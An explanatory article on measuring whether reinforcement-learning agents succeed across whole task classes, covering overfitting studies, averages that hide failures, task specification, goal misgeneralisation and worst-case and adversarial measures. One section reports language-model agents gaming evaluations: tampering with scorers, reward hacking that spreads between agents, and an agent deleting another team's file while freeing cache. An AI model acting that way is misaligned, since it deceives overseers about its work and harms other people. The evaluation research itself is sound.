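# Measuring whether a reinforcement-learning agent succeeds across a whole class of tasks

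## What robust generalisation is and why an average can hide its absence

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated drone course and receives numerical rewards that depend on what happens there. Training adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. This produces a policy, a rule that takes what the agent has observed so far and returns its next action, or a probability for each action it could take. To evaluate an agent, researchers run its policy without training it further. One run from start to finish is a rollout, also called an episode, and the sum of its rewards is its return.

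A task is one fully specified environment with a goal, such as a maze with every wall in place and the reward on one particular square. A task class is the set of tasks on which somebody claims that the agent succeeds, such as every maze up to 25 squares wide with the reward on any reachable square. Task features are the settings that distinguish one task in the class from another, here the walls and the position of the reward. Developers train an agent on some of these tasks, called the training tasks. The test tasks are ones that the agent did not meet in training, and it generalises to the extent that it succeeds on those too. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) covers the strict version of the problem, in which the agent gets no practice on the test tasks and no data from them beforehand.

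For a long time, reinforcement-learning research made little use of the distinction. Kirk and colleagues point out that much of it relied on benchmarks, such as a collection of Atari games, that score an agent on the exact environment it trained in.

### How researchers found that agents memorise

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) used a maze game to test whether agents that score well on their training mazes also score well on unseen ones. The agent walks through a grid, collecting objects that carry positive reward and avoiding objects that carry negative reward, and can earn at most 2.1 points per maze. The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and, during training, also tested them on unseen mazes without using the results to train them. In the simplest kind of maze, agents with a convolutional network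 (a common design for image input) reached 2.1 on their training mazes whatever the size of the training set, but their scores on unseen mazes rose with the number of training mazes: the best three agents averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

In a harsher version of the experiment, the researchers flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half in each training maze, then kept the flips fixed for that maze. An object's appearance therefore didn't indicate whether to collect or avoid it, and an agent could score well only by remembering the particular maze. With up to 1,000 such mazes, the agents still earned 2.0 to 2.1 points in training, but they scored below zero on ordinary unseen mazes.

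Zhang and colleagues also tried the safeguards then in common use, which add randomness to the training environment at test time, either by starting the agent from a random place or by occasionally repeating its previous action. Agents that had memorised their mazes kept their high scores, so adding randomness to familiar tasks is a poor substitute for testing on unfamiliar ones.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured how many training tasks an agent needs to generalise in CoinRun, a platform game they built at OpenAI for the purpose. The character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill on contact. A level ends when the character gets the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 time steps. Only the coin gives reward, so an agent's score is the percentage of levels it completes.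 A program generates each level from a number, the seed, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited.

The team trained nine agents for the same number of time steps, 256 million. Eight of them had fixed training sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels. The ninth met a new level in every rollout, about two million levels in all. The team repeated the whole experiment five times with fresh training sets, and averaged each final score over 10,000 rollouts. It then did the same with a deeper network. A selection of the results, in per cent of levels completed:

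| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

For the simple network, Cobbe and colleagues found substantial overfitting (good results on the training tasks that do not carry over to others) below 4,000 levels, and some even at 16,000. Judged only on the training levels, the agent trained on 100 levels looks like the best of the simple-network agents, but it is the worst of them on levels it has not seen. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of the study, compares scoring agents on their training environments to testing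 on the training set in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples and such a test is widely regarded as worthless.

A small change to a familiar level can make a trained agent fail. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested an agent on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns reward by walking along the line segments of a grid. When they filled in one segment before the start, which left the agent slightly less to do, its reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though they had not chosen the change to make it fail.

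Agents trained with methods newer than those of 2018 still have this problem. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained drone-racing agents on a single track each and tested them on 40 unseen tracks. Their success rate was 0.0%, compared with 69.8% for an agent trained on many tracks. When the researchers added a gate on the path that a single-track agent already flew, the agent passed through the gate and crashed.

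### Success on every task in the class

Separate test tasks expose memorisation, but they do not establish that an agent can do every task in a class, which is often what matters when failures have serious consequences. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), a technical report by Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind, aims to show how an analyst can find out what drives an agent's behaviour. It works through six questions and argues that the analyst cannot answer any of them by observation alone, but has to deliberately change something in the environment and collect rollouts under the change. One of the questions is whether an agent generalises robustly, which the report defines as completing any task in the desired class.

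"Any" here means every task in the class. The per-task success rate, p(x), is the probability that the agent completes task x. It is a probability because both the agent and the environment may behave randomly, so two rollouts on the same task can end differently. For the same reason, evaluators rarely require p(x) = 1. Instead, they set a level c, say 0.9 or 0.999, and require p(x) ≥ c for every x in the class. Déletang and colleagues connect the idea to uniform performance (success at a level that holds across the whole class) and to robustness against an adversary who picks the tasks.

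They see two difficulties in checking it. One is the size of the class. The CoinRun generator accepts 2³² seeds, a little over four billion. At one second per rollout, trying each seed once would take about 136 years, and a single attempt gives very little information about p(x). Where the task features are continuous, like the gate positions on a drone course, the class is infinite. The evaluator must therefore test a sample of tasks, and it is natural to average the results.

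An agent's average success rate does not show which tasks it fails. Suppose the class consists of 400 tasks set in the same open room of 20 by 20 squares, with the reward on a different square in each task. Agent A has a 95% success rate on every task. Agent B always fails the 20 tasks in which the reward is in a four-by-five block in the north-east corner, and always succeeds on the other 380. Both agents have an average success rate of exactly 95%.

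An evaluator who picks a square at random for each rollout and counts the successes cannot tell these agents apart, however many rollouts they run. Each rollout has a 5% chance of failure with either agent, so the count follows the same probability distribution for both. The agents differ in how their failures are spread across the squares, which the count doesn't record. Running two rollouts on each square and recording the results by square would be enough to distinguish them. Agent A would fail twice on about one square in the whole room, and agent B would fail twice on 20 adjoining squares.

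The difference between the agents matters to anyone who relies on them. At a level of 0.9, A generalises robustly over the class and B does not; at 0.99, neither does. If A is allowed one retry after a failure, it completes the task 99.75% of the time, but B keeps failing in its corner however often it tries. If the rewards in actual use lie mostly in the north-east, B's success rate falls from 95% to near zero, while A's stays at 95%. The average is a good measure for someone who will meet tasks in the same proportions as the test and cares only about the total, but it isn't evidence that an agent succeeds on every task.

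Real results are ambiguous in the same way. The best CoinRun agents completed 98.3% of unseen levels, failing roughly 170 of 10,000 rollouts. Those failures might be scattered across levels of every kind. They might all fall on the hardest of the generator's three equally likely difficulty settings, where the success rate would then be about 95%. Or they might all come from one rare arrangement of obstacles that the agent can never pass. The overall score is consistent with all three. Similarly, the drone agent's success rate of 69.8% over 40 tracks could mean that it finishes every track about seven times in ten, or that it always finishes 28 of them and hardly ever finishes the other 12.

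*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how an average can hide a failure to generalise. The study used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents in one environment, then tested them in five. After training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, a model with seven billion parameters improved there from 67.0 to 88.8 points. Its score in WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell from 28.6 to 10.3, yet its average over all five environments rose by 1.8 points, which could be mistaken for a modest general gain.

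### No agreed measure

Déletang and colleagues called the measurement of generalisation an open problem in 2021, and it still is. In June 2026 Green and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning has "no consensus on how to measure generalization". They devised their own score for drone racing, which rewards both finishing a track and finishing it fast, but it too is an average over tracks. Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, describe current practice as running the agent by brute force on many unseen environments and counting the successes. Their main complaint is that the count does not show which actions in which situations led to a failure. Their method learns, from example solutions, a function that should fall steadily as an agent nears its goal, then flags the steps at which a new agent breaks this pattern.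 This locates failures within a rollout, but only for families of closely related tasks in which the agent must reach a goal and avoid unsafe states.

The closest thing to a standard measure is the generalisation gap, the average return on training tasks minus the average return on test tasks. Kirk and colleagues note that an agent that acts at random on both sets has a gap of zero, like a perfect agent, and that the gap can also disappear because the test tasks are easier. They would report the gap only alongside the test score.

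Even the test score depends on a choice that many evaluators make without knowing it. A policy often gives probabilities for actions, and the evaluator can either draw an action from them or always take the most probable one. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compares the two rules on ProcGen, a set of games with generated levels. On unseen levels of the game Miner, agents averaged 5.93 points when they drew their actions. The same agents averaged 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, which is less than the 1.17 earned by random play. Keshari also examined twelve published ProcGen codebases and found that nine drew actions from the policy's probabilities with no explicit choice at that point in the evaluation code. Evaluators need to fix the rule and report it, because p(x) depends on both the policy and its rule for choosing actions.

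### The order of an evaluation

Robust generalisation has no standard measure, so an evaluator has to build the case for or against it in steps. The evaluator first defines in writing the task class and what counts as completing a task, because "every task" and p(x) have no meaning until then. The evaluator then chooses what to measure: the agent's average performance, the share of tasks on which it performs above some level, its performance on the worst task, or its record against an adversary. Running the agent is worthwhile only after these steps.

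The evaluator divides the class into non-overlapping cells and estimates the success rate in each, as Déletang and colleagues did with four quadrants. In the invented room above, separate success rates for each quadrant would show agent B at 80% in the north-east and 100% everywhere else. But a cell's success rate is still an average, and it can hide failures concentrated in a smaller part of the cell. The evaluator therefore looks for better boundaries, and uses the first results to decide which cells to split and where to run more rollouts. Cells with no observed failures need a separate search, because rare failures may not have appeared yet. Many tasks will still not have been run, so the last step is to work out how far the results apply to them.

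## Defining the task class and what counts as success

Researchers usually model a single reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the environment can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward for each step, and the probability of each starting state. When the agent sees only part of the state, the model also includes a rule that turns each state into an observation.

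A contextual Markov decision process extends this to a whole class. It adds a variable, the context, which in the version that Kirk and colleagues use stays the same during a rollout and can change only between rollouts. The context is the list of task features, x, and each value of x gives one task:

Mₓ = (S, A, O, ρₓ, Tₓ, φₓ, Rₓ)

An evaluator defines a task class by naming the features and specifying which combinations of their values are allowed. The task class is X, the set of allowed combinations. All tasks share the same sets of states S, actions A and observations O. Each combination x in X determines a task's starting state (ρₓ), its dynamics, meaning how the environment responds to actions (Tₓ), what the agent observes (φₓ), and the reward that expresses the goal (Rₓ).

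Some features give an evaluator more control over the tasks than others do. In ProcGen, x is a seed, and two neighbouring seeds may produce levels with nothing in common, so an evaluator can't get levels with wide gaps by choosing seeds. In the Distracting Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks with visual distractions, x includes quantities such as colours and the camera angle, which an evaluator can set directly. Kirk and colleagues recommend that benchmarks combine generated levels with directly controllable features like these, because seeds alone limit how precise an experiment can be.

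The task class X is separate from the test distribution D, where D(x) is the probability of drawing task x. The agent's average success rate is the sum of D(x)p(x) over the class, so it changes when D changes. The claim of robust generalisation, p(x) ≥ c for every x in X, doesn't depend on D, so any task with p(x) < c is a counterexample, even if it is drawn only once in a million times. Many published claims specify only a task generator, in which case the class is every task it can produce, however rarely.

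### The success rate on one task

To define p(x), the evaluator needs a success check, gₓ, which takes the record of a rollout and returns 1 if the agent completed task x and 0 if it didn't. Then p(x) is the probability that gₓ returns 1 when the agent runs on task x.

The level c that p(x) must reach depends on how the agent will be used. If a delivery robot makes 50 trips a day and each succeeds independently with probability 0.99, about 60% of days will pass without a failure. If the probability is 0.999, about 95% will.

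The evaluator also has to decide which conditions count as features and which as chance. Suppose one wind pattern in 20 makes a drone crash on every track. If wind is chance, p(x) is 0.95 on every track and the drone meets a level of 0.9. If wind is part of x, one task in 20 has a success rate of zero and the drone fails at any level. Kirk and colleagues treat random seeds of this kind as chance, since nobody controls them outside a simulator. That is reasonable for weather that keeps changing, but an evaluator who cares about performance in the worst wind should make wind a feature.

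### Tasks that no agent can complete

A maze generator may put the reward behind a solid wall. If the class contains even one such maze, every agent's worst-task success rate is zero, so that measure can't distinguish good agents from bad ones. A milder problem arises when chance limits the success rate. If the agent falls into a pit in 3% of rollouts whatever it does, no agent can reach a success rate of 0.99 on that maze.

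In small mazes, a computer can calculate the best achievable return exactly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) does this with a graph algorithm for each of its generated mazes. For a car on an icy road or a simulated aircraft, calculating the best return exactly usually isn't feasible.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this second situation. The agent must stay out of unsafe states forever, and the features fix the starting state, the dynamics and which states are unsafe. For example, when a car must not hit the car in front, the features are its maximum acceleration, which depends on the weather, and the initial relative speed. Some combinations of these make a crash unavoidable. The researchers look for the largest set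 of conditions under which a single policy can stay safe, and train that policy at the same time.

Their method relies on an asymmetry. When the dynamics involve no chance, one safe run proves that a condition is feasible, whereas a crash may only mean that the agent isn't good enough yet. The method keeps a list of every condition that some run has solved, and trains a classifier on a mixture of that list and the agent's latest rollouts. Let d be the density of a condition in the list, r its density in the latest rollouts, s the current agent's success rate on it, and α the share of the mixture that comes from the list. The ideal classifier then gives the condition a feasibility score of

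(αd + (1 − α)sr) / (αd + (1 − α)r).

When α is one half, the researchers' default, and d equals r, this comes to (1 + s)/2. A condition that an earlier agent solved but the current one always fails therefore scores 0.5, whereas a classifier trained only on the latest rollouts would give it zero. A condition that no run has solved yet scores zero whether or not it is possible, so "infeasible" in the classifier's output means "unsolved so far". The method therefore deliberately trains on conditions with low scores, and it also rehearses solved conditions on which the agent now does badly.

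So and colleagues report that the resulting policies covered over 50% more of the challenging conditions than the best existing method across tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In one environment, a simulated hopping robot has to recover over a small gap between two platforms. Once the robot had solved the rest of the terrain, about a third of the training runs went to the gap, and it learned to stay safe there. A robot trained with a rival method that also favours informative starting conditions did not.

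The scoring warrants some caution because the true feasible set was unknown. The researchers counted a condition as feasible if any method in the study kept the system safe on any training run. Almost all the conditions that only one method solved were solved by their own, so their method largely defined the set on which it scored close to 100%. A stronger method could enlarge that set and lower the existing methods' scores without any change in their agents.

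An evaluator can use the asymmetry without the training method by labelling every task as solved by someone (another agent, a planner or a person), proved impossible, or unknown. The evaluator should remove a task from the class only if it has been proved impossible, and should publish the number of tasks with each label. Dropping tasks because the agent under test failed them would make any agent look robust. A single success is weaker evidence when chance affects the outcome, because it shows only that success is possible and is little evidence of whether any agent can reach level c. Instead of excluding impossible tasks, the evaluator can measure regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result.

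### Tasks that conflict

Two tasks can each be feasible even if no single agent can reliably succeed at both. Suppose an agent is placed in one of two rooms, each with two doors. In room 1, the left door leads to the goal and the right door leads to a pit that ends the rollout. In room 2, the doors are reversed. The agent has no way to tell which room it is in.

A policy chooses its action from what the agent has observed, which is the same in both rooms, so it must open the left door with the same probability, q, in each. Its success rate is q in room 1 and 1 − q in room 2. These add up to 1, so the lower one can't exceed one half, however long the agent trains. A policy that picks either door with equal probability reaches this limit. One that always goes left succeeds every time in room 1 but never in room 2. If 95% of test rollouts happen to use room 1, this policy averages 95% and looks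 like a good agent with a small weakness.

Such pairs are easy to create by accident because researchers often hide the context from the agent, as Kirk and colleagues note. An evaluator who finds one can add a clue, such as a sign over the safe door, or narrow the claim to one of the rooms. The evaluator can also make the mistake reversible. If the wrong door opens onto a closet, an agent with memory can look inside, come back and take the other door, and so succeed in both rooms.

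In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments Based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Marcus Hutter asked when a single policy can do well in every environment of a class, in the sense that its average reward over time approaches the best that a policy designed for that environment could earn. He proved that if any policy does this, then so does the policy that maximises expected reward under a weighted mixture of all the environments, updating the weights as observations come in. Some classes, such as the two rooms with pits, have no such policy. Hutter's example of a class that has one is the ergodic Markov decision processes, in which, roughly, the agent can always get back to where it was. The result concerns the long run, whereas an agent with 20 steps to find the goal may use them all finding out which environment it is in.

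### Checking that success is real

In a finite maze without traps, an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the reward. With no time limit, it would therefore count as generalising robustly over every such maze. A fixed limit, like CoinRun's 1,000 steps, is simple, but in a class with both short and long mazes it leaves plenty of time for the short ones and may make the longest impossible. Setting each maze's limit in proportion to its shortest route to the reward avoids this.

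Whether an agent succeeds can also depend on a threshold such as a time limit. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that collects keys in a maze and uses them up opening chests, with reward only for the chests. The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests. It could pass a check that every chest is open if it had plenty of time and fail if the limit was tight, so whoever writes the check has to decide whether the detour matters.

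Agents can also pass a check without doing the task. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and warns that a model may seem to have a capability when it has instead exploited the task or its environment.

Cheating rates differ widely between models. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests, one of which measures how often language-model agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file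 that another team was still using. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, against 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These figures are averages over the scenarios, so they don't show which ones an agent cheats in. They also don't carry over to other tasks, so evaluators have to audit their own checks. Evaluators can look at the final state of the environment instead of the agent's account of it, keep some tests hidden, and read a sample of the rollouts that passed.

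The wording of the task and anything the agent remembers also belong in the specification, because both can affect how the agent behaves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty shared record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. If agents can read one another's submissions between rollouts, the rollouts no longer measure a single p(x).

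### Separating the goal from what accompanied it

Even an accurate success check can't show which goal an agent has learned if pursuing the wrong goal earns the same reward on every task in the class. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that has learned to run to the end completes the same levels as one that has learned to get the coin.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

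An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, so the raw success rate is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, reports results for an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. With the coin moved, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 percentage points may come merely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by calculating how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.

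Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in their experiments. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication with different coin positions, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect it anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in mazes, where Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in a region around the upper right corner. The mouse kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

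Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied tasks that distinguish the true goal from a proxy goal, meaning a wrong goal that mostly leads to the same behaviour. A task distinguishes the two if some policy is best for the proxy but not for the true goal. They built three kinds of maze on a 15-by-15 grid, varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training, and tested the agents only on distinguishing mazes. With standard training on randomly drawn mazes, the agents misgeneralised until that share reached about 10% in two of the environments and 1% in the third. Training on mazes chosen for high regret prevented this at lower shares in most cases, though one such method did worse than standard training in the mazes with keys and chests.

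The arithmetic in the paper's proof that standard training is vulnerable also applies to testing. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction α of the tasks distinguish the two goals. An agent that perfectly pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each of those tasks and nothing on the others, so its average return is within α of the best possible. An agent with entirely the wrong goal can therefore score 99% if 1% of the test tasks distinguish the goals, and 100% if none do. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a more general version of this result: when two goals have the same best policies throughout training, a training process that guarantees only a capable, optimal agent may produce one that pursues either goal.

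So the class has to contain tasks in which the goal and the feature that usually accompanies it no longer occur together, and the evaluator has to report the results on those tasks separately. Choosing these tasks takes some guessing, because the accompanying feature isn't always obvious. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to show that the CoinRun agents were moving right rather than heading for the tall wall at the end of the level. In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the designer wanted yellow things or lines, which the training reward did not distinguish. Predicting such choices from an agent's training is still a research question, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026)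 studies it with toy agents that learn to pursue one object, or two objects in succession.

A failed rollout can also mean that the agent has lost its competence. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed treating capability and alignment with the intended goal as separate dimensions, and pointed out that neither had an obvious measure. More capability is welcome only if the goal also carries over to new situations. Mikulik wrote that for some systems, confusion in a new situation might be preferable to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. The two failures also need different fixes, since training on harder levels won't make an agent that already runs well pursue the coin.

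In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues distinguished failures of capability, where the agent dies or gets stuck, from pursuit of the wrong goal, where the agent misses the coin but reaches the end. Both outcomes count as 0 in p(x), so the evaluator should record which one occurred.

### A specification for a small navigation class

The following specification is for an invented agent, a mouse trained in a maze where the cheese was always in the top-left corner. Its developer claims it can find cheese anywhere.

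| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Features, x | The wall layout, the mouse's starting square and the cheese's square |
| Class, X | Grids of 15 by 15 squares with a solid outer wall. Each of the 169 inner squares is wall or floor, and the top-left one is always floor. The mouse and the cheese start on different floor squares with a route between them |
| Impossible tasks | A graph search finds the shortest route, of length L. The evaluator discards mazes with no route and reports how many there were |
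| Dynamics | The mouse moves up, down, left or right. Each move fails with probability 0.05, independently, and leaves the mouse where it was. This is chance, not a feature |
| Observations | The whole grid, including the mouse and the cheese, so no two tasks look the same |
| Agent | One fixed set of network weights, which draws actions from its probabilities and keeps no memory between rollouts |
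| Success | The simulator's own record puts the mouse on the cheese's square within 2L + 20 moves |
| Other outcomes | The mouse reaches the top-left corner but not the cheese (wrong goal suspected), or reaches neither (competence suspected) |
| Distinguishing tasks | Those in which some shortest route from the mouse to the top-left corner misses the cheese. The evaluator reports them separately |
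| Test distribution, D | A named version of a maze generator draws the walls. The starting square is equally likely to be any floor square with another within reach, and the cheese is equally likely to be on any other square the mouse can reach |
| Claim | p(x) ≥ 0.95 for every x in X |

The class allows about 4 × 10⁵⁰ wall layouts. The time limit allows enough failed moves that a mouse following the shortest route would almost always succeed in any layout, so a success rate of 0.95 is attainable throughout the class.

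## Average, share of tasks, worst task or adversary: choosing what to measure

The mouse's developer claims that p(x) ≥ 0.95 for every maze in the class, which is a claim about the worst maze. A weaker claim could be that the mouse succeeds in 95% of rollouts on randomly drawn mazes, or that it does poorly on at most one maze in a hundred. Each claim uses a different number to summarize the success rates p(x), and the ranking of two agents can change depending on which number is used.

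### Four measures on ten mazes

Suppose a class contains ten mazes, and the test distribution D draws each with probability 0.1. A steady agent has a success rate of 0.92 in every maze. An uneven agent always succeeds in eight mazes, but its success rate is 0.85 in the ninth and 0.50 in the tenth.

The average success rate is, as before,

A = Σ D(x) p(x)

The share of tasks at or above a level B is the probability that a task drawn from D has a success rate of at least B:

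S(B) = Pr[p(x) ≥ B]

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, call this the safety of a policy at level B.

The mean over the worst fraction α of tasks also has a name from finance, conditional value at risk, or CVaR. With ten equally likely mazes and α = 0.2, it is the mean of the two lowest success rates. A more general definition covers tasks with unequal probabilities:

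CVaR(α) = the lowest value of Σ D′(x) p(x) over all distributions D′ with D′(x) ≤ D(x)/α for every x

An adversary may change how often each task comes up, but can't make any task more than 1/α times as common as before.

The last measure is the lowest success rate in the class:

m = min p(x), over all x in X

This is uniform performance expressed as a number, since m is the highest level c for which p(x) ≥ c holds on every task.

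| Measure | Steady agent | Uneven agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.92 | 0.935 |
| Share of mazes at or above 0.9 | 100% | 80% |
| Share of mazes at or above 0.95 | 0% | 80% |
| Mean over the worst 20% of mazes | 0.92 | 0.675 |
| Worst maze | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The uneven agent has the better average, but the steady agent does better on its worst maze. The steady agent reaches B in a larger share of mazes when B = 0.9, but the uneven agent does when B = 0.95, because the steady agent then falls slightly short in every maze. An evaluator who chooses B after seeing the results can therefore choose which agent wins, so the evaluator should set B beforehand, based on the needs of the people who will use the agent.

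The table uses the true success rates, which an evaluator has to estimate. The lowest rate is particularly hard to estimate. If the evaluator runs the steady agent 20 times in each maze, there is a 52% chance that at least one maze will show 16 successes or fewer, giving an estimated worst success rate of 0.80 or below when the true rate is 0.92. In a class too large to test in full, the evaluator is more likely to overestimate the lowest rate, because they will probably never run the worst task.

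### How much a good average guarantees

Let the average success rate be 1 − e, so that e is the average failure rate, and let f be the share of tasks with p(x) < B. The agent fails on each of those tasks with a probability of more than 1 − B. Together they contribute at least f(1 − B) to the average failure rate, and the remaining tasks can't contribute less than zero. So f(1 − B) ≤ e, which gives

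f ≤ e / (1 − B).

With an average success rate of 0.99 and B = 0.9, the limit is 0.01/0.1, so at most 10% of tasks can fall below 0.9. An agent can get arbitrarily close to this limit by always succeeding on 90% of the tasks and having a success rate just under 0.9 on the rest.

The limit is often loose. The uneven agent's average of 0.935 would allow up to 65% of the mazes to fall below 0.9, but only 20% do.

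Similar reasoning shows that CVaR(α) ≥ 1 − e/α. For the uneven agent and α = 0.2 this gives 0.675, which is the exact value because the agent never fails in the other eight mazes. For a single task that D draws with probability w, the guarantee is p(x) ≥ 1 − e/w. To show from the average alone that an agent has a success rate of at least 0.9 on a task drawn once in a million times, an evaluator would need an average of at least 0.9999999. The mouse's class has about 4 × 10⁵⁰ wall layouts, most of which are drawn far less often than that, so no measurable average would establish the developer's claim.

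CVaR gives a stronger guarantee than the share of tasks. If CVaR(α) ≥ B, then less than a fraction α of the tasks have success rates below B. Otherwise, the worst fraction α would consist entirely of such tasks, and its mean would be below B. A high share doesn't limit how bad the remaining tasks are. For example, S(0.9) is 99% whether the agent's success rate on the remaining 1% of tasks is 89% or 0%.

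### An adversary who picks the task

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* links robust generalisation to both uniform performance and adversarial robustness, but how similar those two are depends on what the adversary is allowed to do.

Suppose first that the adversary knows the agent's success rate on every task and can pick tasks from the class with any probabilities D′. The agent's overall success rate is then Σ D′(x) p(x). This is a weighted average of numbers that are all at least m, so it can't fall below m, and the adversary can lower it to m by always picking the worst task. Robustness to this adversary is therefore the same as uniform performance.

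CVaR is the agent's success rate against a weaker version of the same adversary, who can multiply a task's frequency by at most 1/α. When α = 1, the adversary can't change anything, so CVaR equals the average. In the ten mazes, α = 0.1 is small enough to let the adversary pick the worst maze every time, so CVaR equals m.

This adversary doesn't control chance. If it also controlled every random event in a rollout, it could make the agent fail on any task with p(x) < 1. An evaluator who treats the wind on a drone course as a task feature rather than chance therefore makes the adversary more powerful.

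### Adversaries who act during the run

An adversary can do more damage by acting while the agent is running. Suppose a drone completes every track when the wind blows steadily from the left or steadily from the right. An adversary that can choose the wind's direction at each of 100 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ sequences to choose from instead of two, and still more options if it can watch the drone and react. A drone that needs a few seconds to adjust to a new wind may crash under many of these sequences.

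Such an adversary follows a strategy ν, a rule that chooses its next move based on what has happened so far. The agent's success rate becomes p(x, ν), and uniform performance over the larger class means that p(x, ν) ≥ c for every task x and every strategy ν that the rules permit. Doing nothing is normally a permitted strategy, so an agent that meets this standard over the larger class also meets it over the original tasks, but the converse does not hold.

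Much of the research on attacks concerns an adversary who alters the agent's observations but not the environment. At each step, the adversary can change each number in the observation by at most a fixed amount ε. Suppose a signal of 0.9 means the reward is on the left and 0.1 means it is on the right. One agent goes left when the signal is above 0.5, and a second only when it is above 0.85. Without interference, both have a success rate of 1 on both tasks. If the adversary can shift the signal by 0.1, it can lower 0.9 to 0.8. The second agent then always goes the wrong way when the reward is on the left, while the first still never fails on either task.

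An agent's route can also make it fragile. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes two agents that both walk home without hitting any rocks, one of which passes close to a bomb. They earn similar rewards in normal conditions, but under attack, a very small deviation can lead the agent on the riskier route into the bomb.

Finding the worst such strategy is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, in which the attacker's actions are the altered observations. Liang and colleagues point out that a trained attacker may be weaker than the best possible one, in which case the agent looks more robust than it is. They instead work out which actions any permitted alteration could cause the agent to take, and assume the worst of these at every later step. In theory this gives a lower bound on the agent's return, but in practice a neural network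 has to approximate this bound.

Measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of attackers. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the training settings that produce the strongest attacker against one agent often produce an ineffective attacker against another. An evaluator who reuses a few standard attackers can therefore judge an agent robust when the attacks were just poorly tuned. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 learned attackers against each agent in simulated robot-control tasks, compared with the 30 to 200 typical of earlier studies. Even the strongest of these attackers gives only an upper limit on the agent's worst-case performance.

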